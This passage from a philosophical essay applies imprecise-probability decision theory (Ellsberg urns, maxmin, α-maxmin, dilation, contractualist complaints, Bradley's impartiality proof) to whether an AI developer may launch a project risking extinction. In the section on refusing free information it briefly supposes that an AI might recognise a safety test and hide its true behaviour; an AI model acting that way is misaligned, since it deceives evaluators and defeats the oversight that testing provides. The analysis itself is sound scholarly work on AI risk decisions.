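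The developer can use the expected chance only if the evidence determines how much credence each theory deserves. If the evidence supports any credence from 5% to 30% in the second theory, the expected chance could be anywhere from about 5% to 28%, and the person's break-even probability lies within that range.

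## Valuing one person's prospects under a range of probabilities

When the evidence supports only a range of values for q, a person's prospects are a range too. With the project, the person with 40 years left has an expected 49.8 years if q is 0.4% and 37.5 years if it is 25%. If nobody can narrow q down, someone has to judge whether that range is better than 40 years for certain.

Philosophers represent this state of knowledge by a set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds a precise opinion that the evidence allows. You believe whatever all the members agree on. If their estimates of q run from 0.4% to 25%, you believe that q is below 30%, but you have no view on whether it is below 20%. Each member updates separately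 on new evidence.

Having a range of probabilities is different from being confident of its midpoint. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a thousand tosses, and a second coin, which could be biased to any degree, has never been tossed. A probability of 50% might seem right for both. The philosopher James Joyce argues that using the same number hides a difference between how much evidence we have and which way it points. Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the difference shows up when we learn more, since ten heads in a row should change our opinion of the second coin much more than of the first. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't explain why it might be reasonable to prefer betting on the first coin.

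### Ellsberg's two urns

The best-known example of that preference comes from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. You choose an urn and a colour, and win $100 if you draw a ball of that colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to draw from the first urn for either colour.

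No single probability can explain this. Anyone who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think the chance of drawing red from the second is below 50%. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on black, they must think the second urn's chance of black is below 50% too, so the two chances add up to less than 100%. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg argues that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and by a simple rule. This preference for known probabilities is called uncertainty aversion.

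The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have proposed another possible explanation. In real life, someone who offers you a bet often knows more than you do, so people may have learned to avoid bets that the other side could have rigged. People might likewise turn down an AI project because they suspect the developer of hiding something. That suspicion would be a reason to raise their estimate of q, even if they had no objection to unknown probabilities as such.

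### An argument for caution

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argues that we may be averse to uncertainty when choosing for other people. He imagines two 20-year-olds, Ayan and Bashir, with an illness that will leave them severely disabled unless it is cured. Each will have a lifetime well-being of 80 if cured and 30 if not. An established treatment has a 50% chance of curing both and a 50% chance of helping neither, so it gives each of them an expected well-being of 55. There is also a new treatment, but the evidence for it is limited, and its chance of curing both could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

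Voorhoeve's argument has three steps:

1. Rationality doesn't require us to go beyond the evidence by picking an exact probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is between 66% and 100%.
2. Without an exact probability we can't calculate one expected value, but we can calculate a range. For the new treatment it runs from 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30, or 40, to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30, or 70.
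3. Given such a range, we may put more weight on the lower values than on the higher ones.

If the worst expected value has a weight of 0.6 and the best has a weight of 0.4, the new treatment is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70, or 52. That is 3 less than the established treatment, although both have the same midpoint. A health official could therefore choose the established treatment even if its side effects reduced each patient's well-being by up to 3 units.

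A critic would reject the third step. Voorhoeve supports it partly by appealing to the attitudes of the people affected. Studies of people's choices for themselves find that many are averse to uncertainty, many are indifferent to it, and few like it. An official who doesn't know each citizen's attitude can reasonably assume a modest aversion as a compromise. Like the earlier case for deferring to people's attitudes to risk, this argument assumes that the attitude is reasonable.

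Uncertainty aversion differs from the caution about risk in Buchak's theory, which applies even when we know the probabilities, and one person can have both. With a weight of 0.6 on the worst case, our AI project is worth 42.4 years to someone who counts expected years, but only 36.7 to someone who also squares the probability of survival. The second person would therefore rather keep the 40 years.

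### Decision rules for a range

The most cautious of the standard rules is *maxmin expected utility*, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler defended in 1989. Under this rule, we choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The project's lowest expected value is 37.5 years and the alternative is worth 40 at every q, so a developer who followed maxmin would not launch.

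Voorhoeve's calculation uses a more flexible rule, *α-maxmin*, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. It values an option at

α × (worst expected value) + (1 − α) × (best expected value),

where α is a number from 0 to 1. Maxmin is the special case in which α is 1. An α above 0.5 expresses uncertainty aversion, and an α of exactly 0.5 is neutral. With α = 0.6, the project is worth

0.6 × 37.5 + 0.4 × 49.8 ≈ 42.4 years,

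so the developer may launch. To reject the project, someone would need an α above about 0.80, which means giving the worst case at least four times the weight of the best.

The result is very different if the range extends to 95%, the highest estimate on the invented panel of five experts. The worst expected value is then 2.5 years, and even a neutral evaluator values the project at only 26.2 years.

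| Rule | q from 0.4% to 25% | q from 0.4% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 37.5 years: reject | 2.5 years: reject |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.6 | 42.4 years: accept | 21.4 years: reject |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.5 | 43.7 years: accept | 26.2 years: reject |
| Maximality | either is permissible | either is permissible |

*Maximality*, in the last row, rules out an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. The project is better than the alternative at 0.4% and worse at 25%, so maximality rules out neither. Raising the upper bound to 95% doesn't change this, because the project is still better at the lower end of the range and worse at the upper end. Maximality would rule out one of the two only if the whole range were on one side of this person's 20% threshold.

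A related rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an option only if it is best at some probability in the range. It gives the same results as maximality when there are two options, but can be stricter when there are three. Suppose a limited version of the project would give this person 42 years if it succeeded and 30 if it failed, an expected 42 − 12q years. This beats having no project at 0.4% and beats the full project at 25%, so maximality permits it because neither alternative is better throughout the range. E-admissibility rules it out, because the full project is better at any q below 20% and having no project is better from 20% upwards. A regulator who compromises on a limited launch because the experts disagree might therefore be choosing an option that no expert considers best.

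The *smooth model*, developed by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, is one of the main theories of ambiguity that Bradley mentions. It weights each probability in the range by its plausibility, then averages the expected values in a way that penalises low ones. If 0.4% and 25% are equally plausible and we average the logarithms of the expected values, the project is worth 43.2 years. With 95% in place of 25%, it is worth 11.2 years. But if we consider the 95% estimate only 5% likely to be right and the 0.4% estimate 95% likely, the project is worth 42.9 years and the developer may launch. Under α-maxmin, the worst estimate gets the same weight however implausible it is. However, the smooth model needs a precise weight for each estimate, which is hard to supply if the evidence is too thin to support a precise q.

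None of these rules inherently favours leaving things as they are. Our example assumes the person is certain to have 40 years without the project, but that could be uncertain too. Suppose there is between a 0% and a 30% chance that a plague will soon kill this person unless the project prevents it. Without the project, the person can expect between 28 and 40 years. The worst case is 37.5 years with the project and 28 without it, so even maxmin favours launching.

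### Who sets the bounds

With α = 0.6, the project stops being worthwhile for this person when the upper bound passes about 33%. The lower bound hardly matters, since reducing it from 0.4% to zero would add only about a month. Whoever sets the upper bound can therefore decide whether the project goes ahead.

One proposal is to include every competent person's estimate. Elkin argues that sets of probabilities can help with disagreements between epistemic peers, who are about equally well informed and good at judging evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought a set represents a group's disagreement better than any pooled number. If one adviser says 0.4% and another says 25%, a range from 0.4% to 25% at least shows that they disagree.

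But if we count everyone who has published an estimate as a peer, the upper bound rises to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. At that figure the project is worth about two days, and anyone who gives the worst case a weight above 0.2 should reject it. Adding a thousand experts who all put the risk at 1% wouldn't change this, because new panel members can widen the range but never narrow it. A single extreme opinion would affect the result about as much as the dreamer's 90% did when each person's own belief set their prospects.

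A range of published estimates may also not be a range for q. The superforecasters' 0.38% and Dario Amodei's 25%, for example, are for different events, so before using them as bounds we would have to convert both into estimates of the probability that this project will kill this person.

A better approach is to include a probability if the evidence permits it, whether or not anyone has published it. High and low estimates would both need an argument to be included. This won't necessarily narrow the range. If the two reference classes discussed earlier, new technologies and mammals that met humans, were both acceptable guides, q could be anywhere from 1% to 70%. The project would then be worth between 15 and 49.5 years, and a neutral evaluator would reject it.

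Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin have suggested grading each probability by its reliability and applying maxmin only to those reliable enough. Their proposal could exclude the dreamer without excluding a serious pessimist, but someone still has to set the standard of reliability. An exact cut-off might also seem as arbitrary as the exact probability we were trying to avoid. If we can't tell from the evidence whether q is 12% or 13%, we probably can't tell whether the upper bound is 25% or 26%.

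We often don't need exact bounds for the range of probabilities. With α = 0.6, the verdict is the same for every upper bound below 33%, so nobody has to choose between 25% and 26%. The bounds need more care only when people reasonably disagree about whether the upper one is above or below 33%. A developer has an interest in a low upper bound, so it shouldn't be the one to decide this.

The bounds also affect how much evidence it would take to change the verdict. Suppose a system passes the safety test from the pooling example, which halves everyone's odds of catastrophe. A range of 0.4% to 25% then becomes about 0.2% to 14%, which is entirely below 20%, and all the rules above favour launching. If the range had started at 0.4% to 95%, bringing its upper end below 20% would take seven independent tests of the same strength. If it had run from 0% to 100%, with both ends included, no number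 of such tests would narrow it.

This last problem is called belief inertia. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes from it that we should never represent anyone's beliefs by the full range from 0% to 100%. The statistician Peter Walley accepts that someone who starts from complete ignorance can't learn, but notes that people who start from a slightly narrower range can learn quite well. For AI, "nobody knows anything about q" is a much stronger claim than it seems, because it implies that safety tests are pointless.

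### The sure-thing principle

Uncertainty aversion conflicts with the *sure-thing principle*, a basic axiom of the standard theory of rational choice. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some situation, that result shouldn't affect your choice between them. For example, if two routes to work are equally slow when it snows, you should choose between them by thinking only about days without snow.

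Another of Ellsberg's urns shows the conflict. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone with an α of 0.6 values a $100 bet on red at $33. The chance of drawing blue is anywhere from zero to two thirds, so they value a $100 bet on blue at $27 and prefer to bet on red. If both bets also paid $100 for yellow, the chance of winning with red or yellow would be anywhere from one third to one, and they would value that bet at $60. The chance of winning with blue or yellow is known to be two thirds, so they would value that bet at $67. They would now prefer the bet that includes blue, although the only change was to add the same prize for yellow to both.

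A defender of uncertainty aversion can reply that the added prize changes which bet has known odds. We know that 60 balls are either blue or yellow, but not how many there are of each, so paying out on yellow removes the uncertainty from the bet on blue and introduces it into the bet on red. Someone who cares about known probabilities therefore has a reason to switch. Critics will say that this describes the preference without justifying it. Voorhoeve accepts that the sure-thing principle is attractive, but thinks the debate shows that we can't satisfy every attractive principle of rationality at once. If so, there may be several reasonable ways to choose, some of which are averse to uncertainty.

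### Refusing free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved that someone with precise probabilities who maximises expected utility never has a reason to pay to avoid free information. People with imprecise probabilities sometimes do, and an AI version of a coin puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows why.

Suppose there is a known 10% chance that a system is fatal, so the person with 40 years left can expect 45 years from a launch. A perfect testing machine examines the system and prints either A or B. One letter means "fatal" and the other means "safe", but the manual is lost and there is no evidence about which is which. If the developer sees an A, the risk is 100% if A means "fatal" and 0% if it means "safe". The developer has no idea how probable each meaning is, so its range for q, which was exactly 10%, now runs from 0% to 100%. The same happens if it sees a B.

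This widening is called dilation. A developer that follows maxmin would launch if it hadn't read the letter, but would refuse to launch after reading it, whichever letter it was. It can foresee this, so it has a reason not to read the letter. It would even accept a plan that gave the person up to five fewer expected years to avoid reading a letter that nobody can interpret.

White thinks dilation shows a flaw in imprecise probabilities, since we seem to learn nothing about the risk from the letter. Joyce replies that the letter is irrelevant only for someone who thinks both meanings are equally likely, and that anyone who leaned towards one meaning would learn something from it. The imaginary committee includes people who lean each way, so they naturally end up disagreeing when each of them updates correctly. Joyce's reply makes the change in belief easier to accept, but it is still strange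 to pay to avoid the letter.

The problem could come up in practice, because a system that behaves well in a test may be safe, or may have recognised the test and hidden what it would otherwise do. Experts who disagree about how to interpret good behaviour could be further apart after the test than before. A sensible precaution is for them to agree, before running the test, on what each result would mean. If they can, as in the earlier example of a safety test, the result narrows the range.

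### Choices made one after another

Maximality has a different problem because it permits a series of choices that leaves someone worse off for certain. Suppose a regulator has approved an improved version of the project that would give the person one extra month whatever happened. Maximality permits the regulator to switch to a ban, since the ban's 40 years are better if q is 25%. It then permits a switch from the ban to the original version, which is better than the ban if q is 0.4%. These two switches leave the person with one month less, whatever q is.

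Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a similar problem to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. You are about to receive two offers in quick succession, and you know about both in advance:

- **Bet A:** You lose $10 if it rains tomorrow and win $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** You win $15 if it rains tomorrow and lose $10 if it doesn't.

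Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so it seems irrational to refuse both. Nobody with a precise probability of rain would refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60% and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But suppose your probability is a range from 10% to 80%. Bet A then has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Under maximality, you may refuse each bet when you consider it on its own.

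Someone could avoid this by always using the midpoint of the range, which is 45% here. Elga objects that using the midpoint defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence doesn't support an exact probability, it would be odd for it to require you to value a $100 bet on rain at exactly $45. The same objection applies to α-maxmin, which also puts an exact price on the bet ($38 if α is 0.6). Voorhoeve could reply that this exactness comes from the person's attitude, which α measures, so the evidence doesn't have to supply it. But the price also depends on the exact bounds of the range.

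You could instead plan ahead and accept bet B whenever you have refused bet A. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B offers her the same possible winnings and losses whether she has already refused bet A or never heard of bet A. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept bet B in the first case and let her refuse it in the second. Some philosophers disagree. They think it can be rational to stick to a plan simply because making and keeping plans leaves people better off.

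Maxmin avoids the problem. If you took bet A, you would then take bet B, because $5 for certain is better than a worst case of −$5. If you refused bet A, you would also refuse bet B and end up with nothing. Knowing this in advance, you would take bet A. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that maxmin guarantees that people won't refuse both bets, provided they know they will choose rationally later and will remember what they did. Maximality and E-admissibility do not guarantee this, even under those conditions. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that maxmin escapes the original argument, but adds that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

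Other philosophers defend the more permissive rules. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions. (This is Seamus Bradley, not the Richard Bradley cited above on impartial evaluation.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rule may permit someone to refuse both bets as long as it doesn't require them to. They also argue that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which is hard to believe. In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss (2014) treats such cases as evidence for imprecise probabilities and compares them to moral dilemmas, where people also feel torn between options.

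For an AI launch, Elga's problem matters less than the problem of free information. A developer deciding whether to launch one system isn't being offered two bets that together guarantee a profit. A regulator that rules on many projects could face Elga's problem, but it can avoid much of it by recording its decisions and applying the same bounds each time. But testing is one of the main ways to learn about q, so a rule that can favour ignoring test results has a serious fault.

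Even if Elga is right that probabilities should be precise, that would not settle which probability to use for the person with 40 years left, because Elga allows that the same evidence might permit several.

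## Justifying a risk to each person under a range of probabilities

A developer has to justify an AI launch to everyone it exposes, and some people have much more to lose than others. If success would give everyone ten more years, the break-even probability of catastrophe is about 67% for the older person with 5 years left, 20% for the person with 40 and 12% for the child with 75. If the evidence supports any probability q from 0.4% to 25%, the older person gains from the launch throughout that range, but the other two gain only if q is below their break-even probability.

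### Complaints that change places

We can measure a complaint against an option by the expected years a person would lose if the developer chose it. The child can expect 75 years without the project and 85(1 − q) with it, so the child's complaint against launching is

75 − 85(1 − q) = 85q − 10 years,

or nothing if that figure is negative. The older person can expect 15(1 − q) years with the project and 5 without it, and so has a complaint against stopping of 10 − 15q years.

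As q rises across its range, from 0.4% to 25%, the child's complaint grows from nothing to 11.25 years and the older person's shrinks from 9.94 years to 6.25. The two are equal at 20%. Contractualists look for the option whose strongest complaint is weaker, and the evidence doesn't determine which option that is.

Two complaints can have overlapping ranges even though one is always stronger. Someone with 20 years left has a complaint against stopping of 10 − 30q, which runs from 2.5 to 9.88 years. That range overlaps with the older person's, but both complaints shrink as q rises, and the older person's is stronger at every q. We therefore have to compare the complaints at each probability, not just the ends of their ranges.

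A person can also lose from a launch without having the strongest complaint. At 25%, the person with 40 years left loses 2.5 expected years if the developer launches, but the older person loses 6.25 if it doesn't. If only these two people were involved, contractualists who compare expected years would permit the launch throughout the range.

Giving extra weight to the worse off could favour the older person, who has fewer years ahead, or the child, who would have had a much shorter life if they died. In Bostrom's models, such weighting favours launching sooner.

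### Three standards for a range

Suppose a project is justifiable to a person if it improves their prospects. With a range of probabilities, that could mean it improves their prospects at every probability in the range, at least one of them, or under a cautious weighting such as α-maxmin with 60% of the weight on the worst case.

| | Years without the project | Expected years with it | Better at every probability | Better at some probability | Better under cautious weighting |
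|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older person | 5 | 11.3 to 14.9 | yes | yes | yes (12.7) |
| Person with 40 years left | 40 | 37.5 to 49.8 | no | yes | yes (42.4) |
| Child | 75 | 63.8 to 84.7 | no | yes | no (72.1) |

A launch that improved everyone's prospects at every probability would be easy to defend, since nobody could object by citing a different estimate from the range. But stopping the project also fails this standard, because it makes the older person worse off at every probability and the other two worse off at 0.4%. If every option had to pass, the developer could neither launch nor refrain. The standard is usable only if we treat one option as the default and require the other to pass, and someone has to justify the choice of default.

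A test that requires a project to improve each person's prospects at only one probability is far too easy to pass. The developer could quote 0.4% to everybody, no matter how much evidence pointed to 25%. It could also quote different probabilities to different people. Ruth and Sam's project would then pass if the evidence supported any probability of superintelligence from 5% to 20%, although no single probability makes it good for both of them. The test should at least require that there be one probability at which the project improves everyone's prospects.

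Cautious weighting gives each person a definite answer and can also rank their complaints. With 60% of the weight on the worst case, the child loses 2.9 years from a launch and the older person loses 7.7 if the project stops, so the older person has the stronger complaint. The child has the stronger complaint once the worst case gets more than about 80% of the weight. Contractualists who follow this approach need to justify the weight they choose as well as the bounds of the range.

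None of these standards should give every individual a veto. Jeb, the Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern technology, loses from the project at any q above zero, so with a veto he could block it under all three standards, even if the risk were one in a billion. It is better to use a standard to find out who has a complaint and how strong it is, and then compare the complaints.

### Sharing the burden of uncertainty

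Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve have worked out what uncertainty aversion implies when several people are at risk. According to Jabarian's summary in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020), they hold that a policymaker should improve people's prospects, raise total well-being, and reduce inequality in both prospects and outcomes. Rowe and Voorhoeve treat unknown probabilities as a burden on the person who faces them.

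People can bear this burden unequally. Suppose Ann and Bea will each have a lifetime well-being of 80 if a treatment saves their sight and 50 if they go blind. Under the first plan, Ann gets a treatment whose chance of success could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, while Bea gets one with a known 50% chance. Under the second, each gets a treatment with a chance of between 25% and 75%. With 60% of the weight on the worst case and 40% on the best, the first plan is worth 62 to Ann and 65 to Bea, and the second is worth 63.5 to each. Both plans have the same total, but Rowe and Voorhoeve favour the second because it shares the burden equally.

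On this view, even a common-fate risk, in which everyone would die together, can burden people unequally, because uncertainty about its probability matters most to those with the most years at stake. When the probability ranges from 0.4% to 25%, the cautious value of the project is lower than the neutral value by about four months for the older person, 15 months for the person with 40 years left and 25 months for the child.

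Under Rowe and Voorhoeve's approach, governments can also spend more on threats with imprecise probabilities, such as a new pandemic, than on similar threats with known ones, such as traffic accidents. A cautious government would treat our range as a risk of about 15.2%, rather than its midpoint of 12.7%, so it could justify spending about a fifth more to eliminate the risk. The same reasoning supports extra spending on a poorly understood disease that AI might cure.

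Caution can also conflict with equality. Suppose one treatment will cure either both Ann and Bea or neither of them, and another will cure exactly one of them. A cured patient ends up at 80 and an uncured patient at 50. Nobody knows anything about the chances in either case, so both treatments are worth 62 to each patient. The first treatment avoids inequality but leaves it uncertain how well the pair will do, so a cautious evaluator values it at 62. The second is sure to produce an average of 65, so the evaluator prefers it unless its inequality lowers its value by at least 3. Rowe and Voorhoeve allow either choice.

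Like the treatment that cures both or neither, extinction would affect everyone alike, so the uncertainty each person faces is also uncertainty about how humanity will fare. An evaluator who follows Rowe and Voorhoeve may therefore be cautious about both each person's prospects and the overall result. Someone who cared a great deal about uncertainty and very little about equality might even prefer a technology that was sure to kill one person in eight, chosen at random, to one with a 0.4% to 25% chance of killing everyone. I suspect few people would find that preference easy to defend to the victims, but it doesn't ignore anyone's prospects, since each person's cautious estimate of their own risk is lower with the first technology.

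### Two draws from an unknown urn

Jabarian objects that uncertainty aversion can lead a policymaker to reject the better treatment. The objection uses two urns like Ellsberg's, one with 50 black balls and 50 white ones, and the other with 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. You draw a ball from one of the urns, put it back and draw again from the same urn, and a patient recovers if the two colours match.

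If both draws are from the known urn, the chance of a match is 50%. If both are from the unknown urn and a share p of its balls are black, the chance is

p² + (1 − p)² ≥ 0.5,

which is above 50% unless the urn is evenly split. With 80 balls of one colour, for example, it is 68%. The unknown urn is never worse and probably better. But someone who tries to avoid unknown probabilities at each draw will choose the known urn twice.

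This objection to α-maxmin works only if we apply the rule to one draw at a time. If we apply it to the whole plan, two draws from the unknown urn have a worst value of 0.5 and a best value of 1. With 60% of the weight on the worst case, the plan is worth 0.7, much more than the known urn.

The trouble returns if you can reconsider after the first draw. Suppose you draw a black ball from the unknown urn. The urn could still hold anything from 1 to 100 black balls, so the α-maxmin value of a second draw from it is about 0.41, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. You would switch urns and give up the advantage you had planned for. A cautious policymaker should therefore evaluate whole plans and have some way of sticking to them, and so should a company that launches several copies of one AI design.

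Jabarian also asks whose caution should count. If a patient is willing to accept unknown chances for a better result, Jabarian sees no good reason for a planner to impose a more cautious attitude and deprive the patient of the extra well-being. That seems right for one patient, but a developer can't adopt a different policy on extinction for each person.

The Kellogg Center for Philosophy, Politics, and Economics' *PPE Research Group Explores Other-Regarding Preferences Under Ambiguity* (2020) describes an experiment with 287 participants at Virginia Tech, run by two economists and two philosophers, including Rowe. Participants tended to avoid unknown probabilities when choosing for themselves or for one other person. When choosing for several people, they tended to pick the more ambiguous option if it spread the exposure more evenly.

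The researchers take this as a sign that people care about fair procedures. It also suggests that people might tolerate more uncertainty about a risk they all share. However, an experiment with modest payoffs is weak evidence about attitudes to extinction, and people equally exposed to an unknown risk can still have very different outcomes. The results also can't show that the participants' choices were morally right.

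### A proof against uncertainty aversion

Bradley has a more general argument against uncertainty aversion, which relies on three conditions for judging which options are better overall:

- **Impartiality:** It makes no difference which person gets which level of well-being.
- **State dominance:** If one option's outcome is at least as good as another's whatever happens, the first option is at least as good overall.
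- **Weak Pareto:** If an option gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones, it is better overall. This applies only when, whatever happens, the two options differ just in who gets which level of well-being, or each option leaves everyone equally well off.

The restriction in the third condition accommodates egalitarians, who might reject an option that improves everyone's prospects if it increases inequality. "Better prospects" here means better in the judgement of an impartial evaluator.

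Now suppose Jocelyn and Kit, from the washing-up example, will bet on one of two urns, each containing ten balls. The known urn has five black balls and five white ones, and the unknown urn has black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball from each urn. Under the first option, Jocelyn wins if the ball from the known urn is black, and Kit wins if it is white. Under the second, they make the same bets on the unknown urn. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.

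| | Both balls black | Known black, unknown white | Known white, unknown black | Both balls white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jocelyn, known urn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kit, known urn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jocelyn, unknown urn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kit, unknown urn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose uncertainty aversion is correct for both of them. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Each of them has better prospects with the known urn.
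2. In every column, exactly one of them wins under either option. By impartiality, the two options have equally good outcomes whatever happens.
3. By state dominance, the two options are equally good overall.
4. The outcomes differ only in who wins, so weak Pareto applies, and it implies that the known urn is better overall. This contradicts step 3.

Supposing that only Jocelyn is averse to uncertainty doesn't help. If some gamble is exactly as good for Jocelyn as a guaranteed well-being of j, then giving her the gamble and Kit j is as good for her as giving her j and Kit the gamble. The two options are also equally good overall, because whatever happens, they differ only in who gets what. If they were not equally good for Kit, weak Pareto would make one of them better overall, so the gamble must be worth j to Kit too. The same holds for every gamble, so the same attitude to uncertainty must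 apply to everyone.

The conflict arises because a cautious evaluator uses a different pessimistic assumption for each person. Jocelyn's bet on the unknown urn looks poor because the urn might have few black balls, and Kit's looks poor because it might have few white ones. If the evaluator puts 60% of the weight on the worst case, each bet is worth 0.4, even though it is certain that one of them will win 1.

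Bradley extends the proof to common-fate risks, where the same worst case applies to everyone. Suppose Jocelyn and Kit will both live if a ball is black and both die if it is white. The first part of the proof showed that a bet on either urn is equally good for each of them. Because they end up equally well off whatever happens, weak Pareto applies again and implies that the two urns are equally good overall. So an evaluator who accepts all three conditions can't prefer the known urn, even when everyone's life depends on the same ball.

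Bradley uses similar tables to rule out any violation of the sure-thing principle. This excludes Buchak's theory of risk as well.

### Ways out

Anyone who still thinks uncertainty aversion is permissible has to reject one of Bradley's assumptions. Impartiality is hard to reject here, since a developer has no good reason to favour Jocelyn over Kit.

The economist Peter Diamond raised a well-known objection to state dominance. Suppose you can give a prize to Jocelyn outright or toss a coin between her and someone else. One person gets the prize either way, so impartiality and state dominance make the two options equally good, but the coin toss seems fairer. The main theories of uncertainty aversion also depend on state dominance, so the objection applies to them too. Their defenders could keep state dominance by counting unfair treatment as part of a person's well-being. Bradley replies that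 they should then count the harm of facing uncertainty as part of well-being too, which removes the usual reason for adding a special aversion to uncertainty.

One could instead reject weak Pareto. With the unknown urn, Jocelyn and Kit each face uncertainty, but the evaluator knows that one of them will win and the other will lose. Perhaps individual uncertainties that cancel out shouldn't count overall. Bradley finds this hard to accept when options differ only in who gets what, unless the harm uncertainty does to individuals is morally irrelevant. People who favour uncertainty aversion are unlikely to say that it is.

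It is easier to reject the part of weak Pareto about equal outcomes. Ex post prioritarians already do, because they give extra weight to well-being at low levels. Suppose Jocelyn can have either an even chance of 0 or 3 units of well-being, or 1 unit for certain. The gamble has the higher expected well-being, 1.5. But if we weight well-being by taking its square root, the gamble has an expected value of about 0.87 and the certain option has a value of 1. An ex post prioritarian can therefore judge the gamble better for Jocelyn but worse overall, even if nobody else exists.

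This is the part of the condition that matters for extinction. Without it, an evaluator could be neutral about each person's uncertainty and still be cautious about a fate that everyone shares. Bradley points out that such an evaluator would have to explain why the two cases differ morally. Extinction also ends art, science and future generations, but that makes it worse at any probability, so it doesn't explain why an unknown probability of extinction is worse than a known one.

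Bradley also assumes that the evaluator can rank every pair of options, but suggests that people might reasonably suspend judgement when the evidence is thin. Suspending judgement would block the proof. If the unknown urn could contain any share of black balls, betting on it is better for Jocelyn than betting on the known urn at some probabilities and worse at others. An evaluator who ranks prospects only when the ranking is the same at every probability won't say that either urn is better for Jocelyn, or for Kit, so weak Pareto doesn't apply. The evaluator can still call the options equally good overall, because exactly one person wins either way.

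However, an incomplete ranking doesn't support caution. It gives no reason to prefer the known urn, and it leaves launching and stopping unranked for the person with 40 years left. Bradley's proof rules out cautious weighting, but not the standard that requires improvement at every probability, as long as that standard is treated as an incomplete ranking.

### Whether contractualists escape

Contractualists might say that the proof doesn't apply to their view. Bradley's conditions are about which options are better overall, while contractualists compare individual complaints and don't need to add them up or rank outcomes by their goodness.

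Ex ante contractualists also have an independent reason to reject the combination of impartiality and state dominance. If Jocelyn gets Diamond's prize outright, Kit has a full complaint, but if they toss a coin for it, each has only half a complaint. These contractualists therefore prefer the coin toss, even though one person gets the prize either way.

This avoids the contradiction, but uncertainty aversion still leads to strange choices. Suppose using the known urn makes Jocelyn and Kit each 0.05 worse off, whoever wins. The known urn then gives each of them a prospect worth 0.45, while the unknown urn gives them one worth 0.4 if 60% of the weight is on the worst case. Neither has an ex ante complaint against using the known urn. Yet whichever balls are drawn, the winner gets 0.95 instead of the 1 a winner would get from the unknown urn, and the loser is also 0.05 worse off than a loser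 would be. To justify this loss, the policymaker has to tell Jocelyn that the unknown urn might have few black balls and tell Kit that it might have few white ones.

This problem doesn't arise when people share the same fate and differ only in how many years they have at stake. The developer can use 25% as the worst case for the child, the older person and everyone in between. Ex ante contractualists can therefore be cautious about extinction without making conflicting assumptions for different people. They still can't claim that caution makes a policy better overall unless they reject one of Bradley's conditions.

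### Who should bear the burden of ignorance

If the evidence doesn't settle which probability to use, one appealing rule puts the burden of proof on those who impose the risk. A developer would then have to show that q was low enough before launching, rather than the people exposed having to show that it was high.

There are good reasons for this. The developer chose to create the risk and can run tests that outsiders can't. We often let people impose risks on condition that they compensate anyone they harm, but nobody can compensate the victims of extinction. A developer can usually wait and launch later, but can't undo the launch of a fatal system.

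But stopping a project also harms people. Philosophy, et cetera's *Pandemic Paralysis* argues that "mere uncertainty is not sufficient reason to reject a pandemic policy proposal", and that critics have to give reasons for expecting the harms to outweigh the benefits. During a pandemic, people die while officials wait for better evidence. Bostrom similarly compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

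The surgery comparison fits the older person best. With a six-year pause, this person would lose between 6.25 and 9.94 expected years, because they would die before the treatment arrived. With a two-year pause, they would lose nothing in our simplified example, since they would still be alive to benefit. A child's "condition" won't be fatal for 75 years, and a surgeon wouldn't normally operate on a healthy child because an older patient needed the operation.

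Some people who might benefit reject the comparison. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, writing at 58, calls Bostrom's support for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65. If someone that age had 25 years left and stood to gain ten, their break-even probability would be about 29%, above our whole range. They could object on the basis of their own prospects only if they had a higher estimate of q or expected smaller benefits. They could also object for other people's sake.

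The benefits are as hard to estimate as q. Suppose success might add anything from 2 to 20 years. The person with 40 years left can expect between 31.5 and 59.8 years with the project, and their break-even probability is between about 5% and 33%. The older person can expect between 5.25 and 24.9 years, so the project is still better for them in every case. With 60% of the weight on the worst case, the project's value is 42.8 years for the person with 40 years left and 72.5 for the child, and the earlier cautious verdicts stay the same.

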